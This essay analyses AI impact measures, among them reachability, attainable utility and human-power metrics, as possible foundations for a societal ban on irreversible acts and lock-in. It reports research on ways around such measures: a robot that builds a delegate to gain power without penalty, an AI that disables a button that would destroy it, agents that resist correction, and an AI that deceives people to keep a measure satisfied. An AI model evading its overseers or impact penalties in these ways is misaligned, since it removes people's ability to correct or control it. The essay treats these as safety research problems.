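The rule protects people indirectly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. The designers' ability to switch the agent off doesn't appear in the formula, so AUP has to protect that ability by penalizing the agent's gains.

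The rule can penalize an improvement to a whole society more than a disaster. If a new energy source lets a society achieve 50% more of every goal on the list, the scaled penalty is 0.5, the same as for a disaster that halves every ability. Losses can't score more than 1, because no ability with a positive payoff can fall below zero, but the score for gains has no upper limit. An energy source that tripled every ability would score 2, twice the score for destroying every ability. A large enough improvement would therefore exceed any limit a ban set on this score.

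But a measure that ignores gains might not register some acts until it was too late. The company in MacAskill's example, which seizes a share of the sun's output, would at first have taken nothing from anyone. Turner made a similar point about AI on AXRP. He said that if someone applied AUP to a single system powerful enough to take over, the main danger would be that it seized power, and broken vases would matter much less. He suggested penalising an agent for greatly increasing its ability to pursue its main goal, though he doubted there was a clean way to do so.

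The argument for penalising gains assumes that somebody outside the agent needs to be able to stop it. The rest of society is outside a company or an AI system, but nobody is outside society as a whole. So it would make sense for a ban to count both gains and losses for a single powerful actor, but only losses for society as a whole.

A later derivation also supports penalising only losses for society as a whole. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, models a person who knows the true goal and has the same probability $p$ of revealing it to the agent at each step. Until the goal is revealed, the agent's best policy is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty with weight $p/(1-p)$. The penalty is the average shortfall in what the agent could achieve compared with doing nothing. The formula takes no absolute value, so a gain in ability earns a bonus. The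 model suits the long reflection quite well, since people would be keeping their options open until they found out what was worth doing. If they expected this to take a hundred years on average, $p$ would be 0.01 a year and the weight about 0.01, although that weight would multiply the value of the entire future after that.

Turner warns that an agent that maximises its own ability may prevent people from correcting it, and that choosing between losses, gains and absolute changes is still "more of an art than a science".

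### Scoring the six-state society

AUP can also score acts in the six-state model. Suppose delay doesn't matter, and each goal has an attainable utility of 1 if the society can eventually reach a state that satisfies it and stay there, and 0 otherwise. In the baseline state every goal is attainable, so the scaling term is the number of goals.

The goals in the first list are an intact ecosystem, a plural government and a permanent regime. The second list adds a federated government. The last column uses random goals like those in the gridworlds. Each goal assigns each of the six states a payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the society settles in the best state it can reach.

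| What the society does | Three goals | Four goals | Random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses the ecosystem | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.13 |
| Founds the permanent regime | 1/3 | 2/4 | 0.22 |
| Loses the ecosystem and founds the regime | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.42 |

With three goals, losing the ecosystem and founding the regime score the same. With the fourth, founding the regime scores twice as high, though neither act has changed. An environmental group could get the opposite result by replacing "intact ecosystem" with separate goals for forests, rivers and whales. With those three goals plus plural government and the permanent regime, losing the ecosystem scores 3/5 and founding the regime 1/5. The units also matter, because a goal with a reward of 10 instead of 1 counts ten times as much in both the penalty and the scaling term.

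The drafters would also have to decide whether to include goals that most people find repugnant. If they include the permanent regime, an act that made such a regime impossible forever would score 1/3, the same as founding one. If they leave it out, they have judged in advance which futures are worth keeping.

### Who would choose the goals

Random goals seem to avoid this argument, because nobody has to choose them. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough in Options, even though none of them described the hidden goal. The researchers suggest that the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. For example, Turner told AXRP that an agent that dies can't achieve any of its goals.

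In the six-state model, a random goal has an even chance of ranking a state with an intact ecosystem highest. The chance that none of five goals does so is 1/32, so five will almost always detect the loss. The same is true of any other feature that is either present or absent, such as a teaspoon, so random goals can't distinguish losing a teaspoon from losing an ecosystem.

The scores also depend on how the drafters divide the world into states. If plural and federated governments counted as one state, losing the ecosystem and founding the regime would each leave two of four states within reach, and their scores would be equal. The scores shrink as the division gets finer. In a society described by a hundred yes-or-no features, permanently losing one of them would lower the average best payoff by about $10^{-30}$, because with so many states, another that is almost as good is nearly always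 still within reach. Random goals could therefore give useful scores in a gridworld, but not in a country, at least in this simple form.

Turner's thesis also tested how well preserving one set of goals protects others. He compared an AUP agent with an agent that had no penalty, and both acted for ten steps before learning their true goal. Across 1,000 random unseen goals, the AUP agent did better on 780 in the Options world but on only 493 in Damage, about what chance would give. In both worlds, it did far better when the true goal was the one the tests were designed around, reaching the square without the side effect, and it lost little when the true goal was the exact opposite. So the list doesn't have to contain the right goal, but how well it protects unlisted goals seems to vary a lot between worlds.

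On AXRP, Turner recommended choosing auxiliary goals of the same kind as the agent's main goal. If the main goal is about objects, the others should be about objects too, not about the position of every molecule. A society has no main goal to guide this choice. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could draw up a list, but its goals would have to represent people who want incompatible things. The autoencoder in SafeLife removed the need for people to choose goals, but the number it produced had no obvious meaning and could differ between training runs. Two enforcement bodies with separately trained networks might therefore disagree about the same act.

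Reachability doesn't depend on a set of auxiliary goals, which a reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* saw as an advantage, but it does depend on the set of states, as the six-state model shows. Voters can at least read and argue about a list of goals, which they can't do with a division of the world into $10^{30}$ states.

The 2026 variant with a self-adjusting weight replaces goals with a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, simple rules or any other source of a numerical score. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati have each overseer score the proposed act and a cautious default, such as deferring to a human. The penalty is still a sum of absolute differences, now between each overseer's two scores. The overseers need not agree about what is good. The self-adjusting weight keeps the rate of bad outcomes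 near a chosen target and makes a scaling term unnecessary. Overman and Bayati report that weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on programming tasks.

A society could do something similar by having an ecologist, a constitutional court and a central bank each score a proposal. This would be much more practical than AUP because none of them would need to calculate what people could still achieve afterwards. But the penalty would no longer be tied to irreversibility. An overseer may give an act an unusual score because it is expensive, unpopular or new, and the penalty would rise even if people could undo the act the next day.

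## Whose ability to change course is measured

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what one agent could achieve if it always made the best available move. In a gridworld, that agent is the robot. The six-state model also treated the whole society as one agent, as if everybody would help to undo a mistake. But most mistakes benefit someone, and those people may be strong enough to prevent a reversal. The drafters of a ban therefore have to decide whose abilities the score should measure.

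### Humanity, blocs and single people

Suppose two blocs of countries share the world of the six-state model. Both must agree to any change of government, but either one alone can destroy the ecosystem. If they federate, they can agree to separate again, so together they can still reach all six states, and the joint score for federating is 0.

For one bloc, the reachability of a state is the bloc's best chance of getting there, given how the other bloc will behave. Suppose the other bloc would agree to any change except dissolving a federation. Before the two federate, the first bloc can get to all six states. Afterwards it can never return to the two states with a plural government, so federating scores 2/6, or 0.33. If each bloc would refuse to let the other dissolve the federation, federating scores 0.33 for each bloc separately and 0 for the two jointly.

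A more cautious scorer might assume that the other bloc refuses every change. At the far end is an ordinary person who can change neither the government nor the ecosystem, in a world where nobody else is about to change them either. The undiscounted scores are:

| What the society does | Both blocs jointly | One bloc, if the other refuses only to dissolve a federation | One bloc, if the other refuses every change | A person who can change nothing |
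|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federates | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Loses the ecosystem | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Founds the permanent regime | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

At first, a bloc whose partner refuses everything can reach only two states, a plural government with the ecosystem and one without it. Federating and founding the regime each replace those two states with two others, so they score the same, twice as high as losing the ecosystem. For this bloc, an agreement that needs the partner's consent to undo is as final as one that nobody can undo. A ban based on this worst case would forbid most treaties. The powerless person can reach only one state at any time, and every change replaces it with another, so every change scores 1/6.

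A personal score would be more informative if the states described that person's own life. Someone imprisoned for life has lost almost every option, but the joint score for the sentence is 0 because humanity could jointly release them tomorrow. The joint score is also 0 when a majority takes the vote away from a minority, because the majority could give it back. Protecting people from each other therefore requires a measure for individuals or for groups smaller than humanity. But a law that scored every person's options would also register every emigration and divorce, and its enforcers would have to forecast billions of lives.

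A compromise is to ask whether a large enough coalition could undo the act. A coalition can reach a state if its members have a joint plan that gets there whatever everybody else does. A larger coalition can always follow a smaller one's plan, so a test that accepted any coalition would be the same as joint reachability for humanity as a whole. The drafters therefore have to set a minimum size and require that every coalition of that size could undo the act. Lowering the minimum makes the ban stricter, from the joint test when the minimum is everybody to the individual test when it is one person.

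Suppose there are three blocs, and any two of them can change the government. Federating scores 0 for every pair if any two can also dissolve the federation, but 2/6 for every pair if the treaty requires all three to agree. The score therefore depends on the exit clause, which the founders can rewrite before they sign. This seems to me the most useful feature of the coalition test, since a ban could push people towards treaties they can leave.

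By setting a minimum size, the drafters write part of a world constitution. They could avoid this choice by scoring every possible group. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention in a footnote that one could define any group's collective power by its ability to attain collective goals, and base the total on all groups. With only the 193 UN member states as actors, there would be about $10^{58}$ groups.

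### What people could do and what they will do

Suppose now that the rulers of the regime in the six-state model can dissolve it at any time but never would. All six states are still reachable if everybody, including the rulers, follows the best policy for reaching them. Founding the regime therefore has a joint score of 0, or about 0.003 with a discount of 0.99, the same as federating.

For this reason, MacAskill rejects definitions of lock-in that rely on impossibility. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he writes that the term suggests a state society cannot escape, but the central cases he worries about are ones in which powerful people shape society in a certain way and keep doing so, even though they could change their minds. He also considers defining lock-in as any state of society that persists with high probability. A loose standard for persistence makes this definition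 too broad, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, which never stays in one state for long. The definition also misses turning points. For example, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligent AI might affect the whole future, even if the dominant country's government later changes beyond recognition.

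MacAskill prefers the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. An important feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes having a non-trivial probability. Their examples include human extinction and the departure of independent groups into space in different directions, if this makes global coordination permanently infeasible. Neither the definition nor MacAskill sets a threshold for how uncertain the outcome must be beforehand or how far the uncertainty must fall, which is why he finds no clear line between lock-in and other lasting influence.

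The three authors base their definition on the probability that an imagined observer would assign. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Nobody is in that position, so anyone applying the definition has to guess what the observer would conclude. The definition allows for this uncertainty. Someone can give a 50% chance that an institution is very stable, meaning a 50% chance that the observer would be nearly sure it will last.

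A version of reachability based on likelihood would replace the best policy with a forecast one:

$$L(x;y) = P\left(\text{society ever reaches } y \text{ from } x \mid \hat{\pi}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the forecast of how everybody will act in each state. $L$ cannot exceed undiscounted reachability, because no forecast behaviour can do better than the best possible behaviour. The score would then be the average fall in $L$ over all states.

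Suppose nobody will ever destroy the ecosystem. Under a plural government, the blocs have a 60% chance of federating at some point, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will found the regime. Once in power, the rulers have a 5% chance of ever giving it up, after which the chance of federating is again 60%. Founding the regime lowers the likelihood of plural government from 1 to 0.05 and that of federation from 0.6 to 0.03. The score is (0.95 + 0.57)/6, or about 0.25, compared with 0 in the version based on possibility.

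The likelihood version also addresses a problem with the list of auxiliary goals, where ruling out a permanent regime forever could score as badly as founding one. Under undiscounted joint reachability, the penalty for making the regime impossible is two states out of six, or 0.33. Under the forecast above, the penalty is 0.1/6, or about 0.02, because the regime was unlikely anyway.

But suppose the blocs federate and everybody is so happy with the result that nobody will ever want to dissolve the federation. The likelihood of returning to plural government falls from 1 to 0, and federating scores 1/6 (0.17), two-thirds of the dictatorship's score. Any lasting agreement counts as a loss on this measure, even one that everybody remains free to reverse. The abolition of slavery would also count as a loss, to the extent that it made slavery's return unlikely.

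The forecast would have to cover what each powerful actor will choose in every situation it might face, possibly for centuries. Founders of a regime have an obvious reason to promise that they will step down, so the score would depend on whether the enforcers believed them. Publishing the forecast could also change people's behaviour, since an official finding that the rulers will never yield might discourage the opposition that would have removed them. Heitzig and Potham raise the same general problem for AI systems that act on a model of the world, because these systems will sometimes have to predict things that their own predictions influence.

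The coalition test avoids some of this. Finnveden and his colleagues note in Forethought's paper that an institution can be "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions", where "those people" are the few it answers to. Suppose the ban requires that any majority of the population could undo an act. The regime then scores 0.67, because most majorities exclude the rulers and cannot undo the act without them, while the popular federation scores 0. The enforcers don't have to judge whether the rulers are sincere, but they still have to forecast whether a revolt would succeed, which depends on relative strength.

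It would fail in a case that MacAskill thinks more likely than an enforced dystopia. Rulers with sufficiently advanced technology could design the next generation to endorse the regime, and would then not need surveillance or force. The coalition test gives such a regime 0 because any majority could dissolve it, even though none would. The likelihood test does register the regime, but gives the same kind of score to the popular federation. Telling the two apart requires a judgement about how people came to want what they want, which neither a set of states nor a forecast of behaviour includes.

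### Measures for several parties

Researchers have extended impact measures to more than one party, mostly for a single AI system that serves or affects several people. The obstacle they face is visible in the derivation that favours penalising only losses, which Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) also work through in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The person in that model only reveals the true goal, so the agent's options and the person's interests cannot conflict before the goal arrives, as they can in a shared environment. Besides the risk that the agent resists correction, Turner and colleagues mention that it might move so far away that people can't easily reach it.

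Turner had considered the case of several people a year earlier, in a talk published as *conservative agency with multiple stakeholders* (2021). In his example, an agent serves two people who want different drinks. They can bargain over what it should do, but the policy they agree on usually makes it specialise in one drink and destroys the option of changing later, which is bad if their bargaining power or tastes may change. His modified version of AUP keeps the agent where it is until somebody gives it a new goal, so the two people can renegotiate. He had spent less than 20 hours on the idea and had hardly thought about more than two people. He also listed problems it does not solve, including the case of several agents, where one agent may be able to make tea and still prevent another from making any. The bloc that refuses to dissolve the federation in the six-state model is in the first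 agent's position.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, go further by measuring what others can achieve instead of what the agent can. They give the agent an extra reward when it finishes its task:

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

The agent's own reward is $r_1$, and $s'$ is the state in which it leaves the world. Each value function $V$ measures how well somebody could expect to do from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right one. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which the researchers call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and everyone else's prospects count.

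One test used a small grid where two agents each had to build a box in a locked factory, with only one key between them. When the agents acted at the same time and the first gave no weight to the second, the first scored −24 and left with the key, and the second scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's to −33, so the first agent returned it once the weight exceeded 1/90. Such a small weight prevented most of the harm only because the harm was large and the first agent lost little by avoiding it, which is not typical of disputes between countries.

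Another of their examples is more relevant to a ban. An agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the next agent, who could enter the grid at any of several points. If the agent maximises the average prospects of the possible next agents, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximises the worst prospects, it moves the doll closer to the agent furthest away. If it counts only losses compared with the start, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt one agent and the others' gains would not count. The facts and the value functions are the same in all three cases, so enforcers who combined the same scores by different rules would forbid different acts. The third rule would tend to forbid any change that hurt anybody.

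*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) discusses giving individuals and groups separate weights, giving larger weights to those who are worse off, and having the members of a group vote on a single value function. In its example, an agent that gives Alice a large weight gives up 50 points to build a fence round her garden, and Bob then has to walk the long way round. Protecting one party more heavily can leave another worse off, and somebody has to set the weights.

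Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The other agents follow fixed policies, so they can react to the state the first agent leaves behind, but they never learn or change their strategy. The researchers don't say how to obtain a realistic set of value functions. People's rewards may also be on very different scales, so a group that reported its losses in larger units would get more weight.

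Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham deal with the problem of scale in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They define every goal as an event that either happens or doesn't, so a person's ability to attain it is a probability between 0 and 1. If $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$ from state $s$, that person's power and the AI's reward for the state are

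$$X_h(s) = \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta} \qquad\qquad U(s) = -\left(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\right)^{\eta}$$

$X_h$ is roughly the number of goals that the person can choose between, and its base-2 logarithm gives power in bits. Setting $\zeta$ to 2 favours reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50% each, counts as only 1. The exponent $\eta$, set at 1.1, discourages the AI from making people powerful at one time at the expense of their power at another. The exponent $\xi$ controls aversion to inequality between people. Because $X_h$ is raised to a negative power, a loss matters much more for people with few options than for those with many.

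When $\xi$ is 1, no gain in one other person's power, however large, can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. The 2026 paper shows that, more generally, this guarantee holds against gains by up to $2^{\xi}-1$ other people, which is only one person when $\xi$ is 1. So if three people have two options each and $\xi$ is 1, the AI may take away one person's choice if it gives the other two more than four options each. For the guarantee to hold against gains by all eight billion people alive, $\xi$ would have to be about 33. At that value, the total in practice depends only on the power of whoever has least, so a ban based on it would consider only that person's losses.

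Heitzig and Potham's later version takes a logarithm of the same sum, $P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}$, so the total is also in bits. It can treat the two blocs as two people. Let $\xi$ be 1, let the six states be the goals, and let each bloc agree to everything except dissolving a federation. The total is 1.58 bits at the outset. Federating lowers it by 0.58 bits, losing the ecosystem by 1 bit, and founding a regime that nobody can remove by 1.58 bits. Suppose instead that bloc A founds a regime that A alone could dissolve, and never will. Bloc A keeps all six states, and bloc B is left with two. The joint score for this act is 0, as before, but the total falls by 1 bit, as it does when the ecosystem is lost.

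That result depends on my assumption that A will never step down. Heitzig and Potham designed their AI to work without knowing anybody's goals, so it averages over all the goals other people might have. A ruler determined to stay would be treated as someone who might want anything, including to resign, so B's prospects would look better than they are. They suggest that a later version could weight goals by how likely people are to hold them, which would bring back the forecast of what people will choose.

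The formula is also designed to ignore great power. Under one of its axioms, adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged. A company that took a large share of the sun's output would lower the total only once someone else lost options as a result.

The evidence for this is mostly mathematical. The 2025 paper reports one simulation, with one robot and one human in a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way, without knowing which square the human wanted to reach. With only one human, the simulation couldn't test the rule for inequality. The 2026 paper has no experiments, but it analyses what such an AI would do about its own off switch. In a simple model, for most parameter values, the AI would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people who relied on its help would lose that help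 for good. Anyone who wanted an enforcer to protect human options would have to consider whether it would let people abolish it.

### Acting through somebody else

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures himself, found a way around any score that measures only the agent's own abilities. In his example, a robot in a long corridor earns 1 point by standing on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that would let it teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. To stop the robot from using them, the designer adds an auxiliary goal that gives a large reward for standing on a red button reachable only by teleporting.

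If the prize is 100, the discount factor is 0.9 and the nearest device is two moves away, the auxiliary goal has a value of 72.9. Moving one step closer raises this to 81, and moving one step away lowers it to 65.6. The penalty for either change far exceeds the reward for the blue button. So far the penalty works as intended, because the robot zigzags down the corridor, always exactly two moves from a device, and reaches the button without gaining any power.

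Then Armstrong lets the robot build a second robot from nearby materials. While it builds, it stays two moves from a device, so the penalty stays at zero. The second robot has the same main goal, but the penalty still refers only to the first. The first robot then stands still forever, while the second walks into an alcove, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button. The second robot can also promise to carry the first to the red button if asked, at exactly the speed that keeps the auxiliary goal's value unchanged, though the first never asks. The trick works whether the penalty compares an act with skipping that one act or with never having acted at all.

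One critic replied that building a second robot able to weaken or control the first would change what the first could attain, and so should carry a large penalty. That holds for a careless design, but the first robot can choose a design whose responses keep the first robot's score constant. Armstrong later argued that the second robot may need no constraint beyond its first action. Turner accepted the problem, writing that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking the power it can actually exert. He called this the main open challenge in measuring impact, but still thought it plausible that somebody could define an agent's own power cleanly.

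Governments and firms could use the same trick. Suppose a ban limits how much any government may change its own abilities. A government could charter a company, give it capital and a purpose, and leave it alone. The company then claims a large share of the resources of space and promises to supply the government with whatever the government could have obtained anyway, so the government's own score barely changes. Company accounts already treat a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one body, and a ban could do the same. But Armstrong's robot gives no orders after building its delegate, so a test of continuing control might not detect this kind of arrangement.

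This method is unreliable today because human delegates have aims of their own. Finnveden and his colleagues point out in Forethought's paper that AGI would let people delegate all of an institution's tasks to machines designed to pursue its goals. The technology that the ban relies on would therefore also widen the loophole.

Scoring other people's abilities closes much of this gap. In the six-state model, suppose bloc A funds a movement that founds the regime and promises to dissolve it whenever A asks. A has lost nothing, so its own score and the joint score are both 0. Bloc B has lost access to four of the six states, whoever founded the regime. But B's score doesn't identify who is responsible, and it rises only once the regime is in place. To stop A beforehand, enforcers would have to score the funding of the movement, which would require forecasting what the movement will do.

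## Which differences between states count, and over what time

Whoever's abilities are measured, both formulas depend on a set of states, so somebody has to decide when two situations are different enough to count as separate states. That decision can raise an act's score from zero to the maximum, or change which of two acts scores as worse. Somebody also has to choose a time span, because a loss that lasts a century is permanent for people alive today but not for a civilisation that may last millions of years.

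### Too much detail and too little

If states are described in complete physical detail, even eating a sandwich is irreversible. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, call this the fundamental challenge for any measure of impact. A complete description would include details nobody cares about, such as whether the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. Two different acts then lead to futures with almost no states in common, so any act makes unreachable nearly every state that the alternative would have left reachable. A reachability measure would therefore give both eating a sandwich and staging a coup close to the highest possible score.

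Adding one detail is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the six-state model also includes an archive that records whether the society has ever federated, and nobody can erase the record. The model now has ten states, because a federated society always has the record, while a plural government or a permanent regime may or may not have it. Federating had an undiscounted score of 0 in the original model, since people could dissolve the federation, but it now scores 4/10 because the society can never again reach the four states without the record. Every society keeps records and memories, so a description that includes them makes every recorded act irreversible.

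Too little detail hides losses instead. If a model treats the whole world as a single state, it registers no loss. If the six-state model leaves out the ecosystem and distinguishes only the three governments, destroying all of nature scores 0. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of waste the plant releases. The system chooses a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because a high weight makes the system shut the plant down and a lower one lets it release the poison.

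### How a finer description reverses a ranking

Two reasonable descriptions of the same society can also give different answers. In the original six-state model, losing the ecosystem scores 0.50 and founding the permanent regime scores 0.67. Suppose an ecologist points out that "intact ecosystem" covers nine mixtures of forest and grassland, and that people can turn any of them into any other. Counting the lost ecosystem, there are now ten possible conditions, which combine with the three governments to make 30 states.

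Losing the ecosystem leaves only three states reachable, those in which it is lost, so the loss now scores 27/30, or 0.90. The permanent regime leaves ten states reachable, one for each condition of the ecosystem, and still scores 20/30, or 0.67. The ranking of the two has reversed, although nothing in the world has changed.

The cause is a simple rule. If the ecosystem and the government change independently, the undiscounted score for a loss in one of them is the share of its possible conditions that are no longer reachable. An interested party can therefore raise or lower a score by adding detail in the right place:

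| Description of the society | Loses the ecosystem | Founds the permanent regime |
|---|---|---|
| Original six states | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Two variants of the intact ecosystem | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Nine variants of the intact ecosystem | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Nine variants of the intact ecosystem and ten replaceable forms of government | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Eighteen variants of the permanent regime | 0.50 | 0.10 |

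In the last row, the rulers can never lose power, but eighteen cabinets can take turns in office. An act's score rises when the measure draws finer distinctions among the things the act destroys, and falls when it draws finer distinctions among the things that remain. Conservationists would therefore want the law to distinguish many kinds of forest, while the founders of a regime would want it to distinguish many kinds of regime.

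### Choosing features that mean something

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to ignore most physical detail and describe the world by a very large number of chosen variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these variables have the same values, and continuous variables are rounded into bands. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$ and $X$ is the event that the AI is switched on, the penalty is

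$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact as the largest difference that switching it on makes to the probability of any combination of values of a chosen set of variables. The variables don't need to be important or precisely defined, because they work as tripwires. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with millions or billions of them, a very capable AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. They leave out variables too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption.

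Tripwires suit that purpose better than they suit a ban. They detect large changes of any kind, so a popular treaty would trigger them as well as a coup, and they can't show whether a change is permanent. Drafters could put the same variables into relative reachability, which does measure loss, but then the rule about shares applies, as it did with the hundred vases. Permanently losing the "yes" answer to any yes-or-no question scores 0.50, whether the question is about the Amazon rainforest or a particular office block.

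The drafters could instead allow only natural categories, which would exclude the eighteen cabinets. But Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to distinguish natural categories from artificial ones. They refer to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before the date supports "all emeralds are grue" as much as "all emeralds are green". Similarly, an AI that learned the meaning of "preserved forest" from examples might settle on a category that covers standing forests before 2050 and car parks after that, because every example from before 2050 would fit.

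Lindner and colleagues point out another weakness of coarse features. An advanced AI system might predict consequences better if it changed how it represents the world, but its designers would then lose control over the level of detail. If a society relied on such systems to enforce a ban, the law's meaning could change whenever they were upgraded. The drafters could prevent this by writing the features into the law and requiring every enforcer to translate its own model into them, but somebody would have to check the translation.

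### Weights and representative states

The weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggest for individual states go into relative reachability like this:

$$d = \sum_{s} w_s \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

Weights that add up to 1 can cancel the effect of the nine variants. Each of the original six states had a weight of 1/6. If the nine variants under each government share that 1/6 equally, each gets 1/54, and the score for losing the ecosystem returns to 27/54, or 0.50. The regime's score stays at 0.67. This works only because someone has decided that the nine variants are one kind of thing, and a botanist might count them as nine kinds.

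The version of reachability that allows for similar states would help with excessive detail, but it does not solve this problem. Once the ecosystem is lost, the nine intact variants are all equally unreachable, however similar they are to each other, so all 27 states still count as lost and the score is still 0.90.

Drafters can also give some states no weight. Suppose they decide that only two states are worth keeping within reach, an intact ecosystem with a plural government and an intact ecosystem with a federation, and give each a weight of 0.5. Losing the ecosystem then scores 1, founding the regime scores 1, and doing both also scores 1. The measure no longer distinguishes one disaster from two, which is the fault that relative reachability was meant to remove. Some weight on bad states is therefore useful, because it lets the measure score two disasters as worse than one.

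Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. This is reasonable for a household robot, whose owner knows which vases are valuable, but less so for a ban justified mainly by the possibility that people are badly wrong about what is valuable. In Aristotle's Athens, the citizens who gave the feedback would have put very little weight on a society without slaves.

Using a selection of representative states has a similar problem. If the states are chosen at random, the selection reflects how the states were divided in the first place, and in the 30-state version nine out of ten selected states would on average have an intact ecosystem. If they come from experience, as in the 2020 experiments where the network drew its goals from states the agent had already visited, the selection leaves out states that have never occurred. Before 1977, when doctors recorded the last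 natural case of smallpox, every state in recent history contained the disease. Leaving aside laboratory stocks, eradication made all those states unreachable, so a measure using states drawn from history would have given this major medical achievement the maximum score for irreversibility.

*Low impact agency*, a 2023 review of the research, concludes that even defining low impact raises many theoretical and practical problems. It recommends stating openly which unsolved part of the problem a solution depends on. For a law based on reachability, this would mean publishing the list of states and weights along with the formula, so that opponents could recalculate the scores with their own list.

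### Whether to measure states at all

Alexander Turner thinks the difficulty comes from looking at states at all. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he argues that impact happens to agents and not to the world. If somebody jumbled stars that nobody can ever reach, the state of the universe would change enormously, but it would make no difference to anyone. Someone who gets a $20,000 bonus feels that it matters just as much if they imagine having no idea what anything is made of. Turner concludes that people judge impact by their ability to get what they want, so a description of the world needs only enough detail to represent what they care about.

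He anticipates the reply that impact might be people's ability to reach different states, weighted by how much they care about each. He calls this his own theory "with extra steps". That description fits weighted relative reachability quite well.

The six-state model partly supports him. With the list of three goals, losing the ecosystem and founding the regime each scored 1/3. Dividing the intact ecosystem into nine variants leaves both scores unchanged, because any of the variants satisfies the goal. Random goals assign a payoff to each state, so the scores do change. Going from six states to 30 raises the score for losing the ecosystem from 0.13 to about 0.23 and lowers the score for founding the regime from 0.22 to about 0.06. Attainable utility therefore avoids the problem only if people write the goals in terms that don't depend on the division into states, and the drafters would then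 be back to disputing which goals to include.

One reader of the post, riceissa, objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts before it could tell which acts have a high impact, whereas a change of state seems easier to calculate. Another reader, Matthew Barnett, replied that slightly wrong goals may do little harm in a list used only to measure impact, although they could be catastrophic as the AI's main objective. This is a fair reply for a single robot, but the gridworld results on unlisted goals were mixed, and a government would have more to gain than a robot from finding goals that the list omits.

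The commenter johnswentworth raised a harder objection, that people's goals refer to their own picture of the world, which may contain things that don't exist. Some people, for example, care about the happiness of ghosts. If the measure protects what people believe they can attain, an AI can satisfy it by deceiving them, but if it protects what they can really attain, it's unclear what preserving the happiness of ghosts would mean. Turner agreed that the formulas aren't quite right as an explicit objective, and added that an AI might distract someone about to notice a danger, because noticing it would lower their estimate of what they could attain. A society would face this problem whenever a community asked it to protect a mountain in which the community believes its ancestors live. Reachability avoids the problem by referring to the mountain itself, which is one reason to keep some states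 in the definition.

Daniel Filan suggested a more practical approach in the same discussion. He would start with situations in which an AI system might have an undesirably high impact and look for what they have in common, instead of analysing the meaning of "impact". Drafters could do this with a list of test cases. For example, they could reject any division into states under which the permanent regime scored lower than a change of cabinet. Turner prefers to start from intuitions because people who argue about test cases often mix up different worries. Courts have long used test cases despite this problem, and a list would at least show rival countries what they were agreeing to.

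### States that nobody can describe yet

A list of states or goals contains only what its authors have thought of. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on TurnTrout's post, gives a legal example. American law traditionally held that a landowner owned everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". This treated land as two-dimensional, and nobody needed to be more exact until aircraft arrived. Owners could then in theory have sued every airline that flew over them. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946.

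Suppose the six-state model leaves out the settlement of other planets because its designers don't know it will become possible. Adding settlement, which is irreversible, gives twelve states. A permanent regime that forbids settlement leaves two of them within reach, so the correct score for founding it is 10/12, or 0.83, instead of the 0.67 calculated from six states. Losing the ecosystem scores 0.50 in both versions, provided that settlement doesn't depend on the ecosystem.

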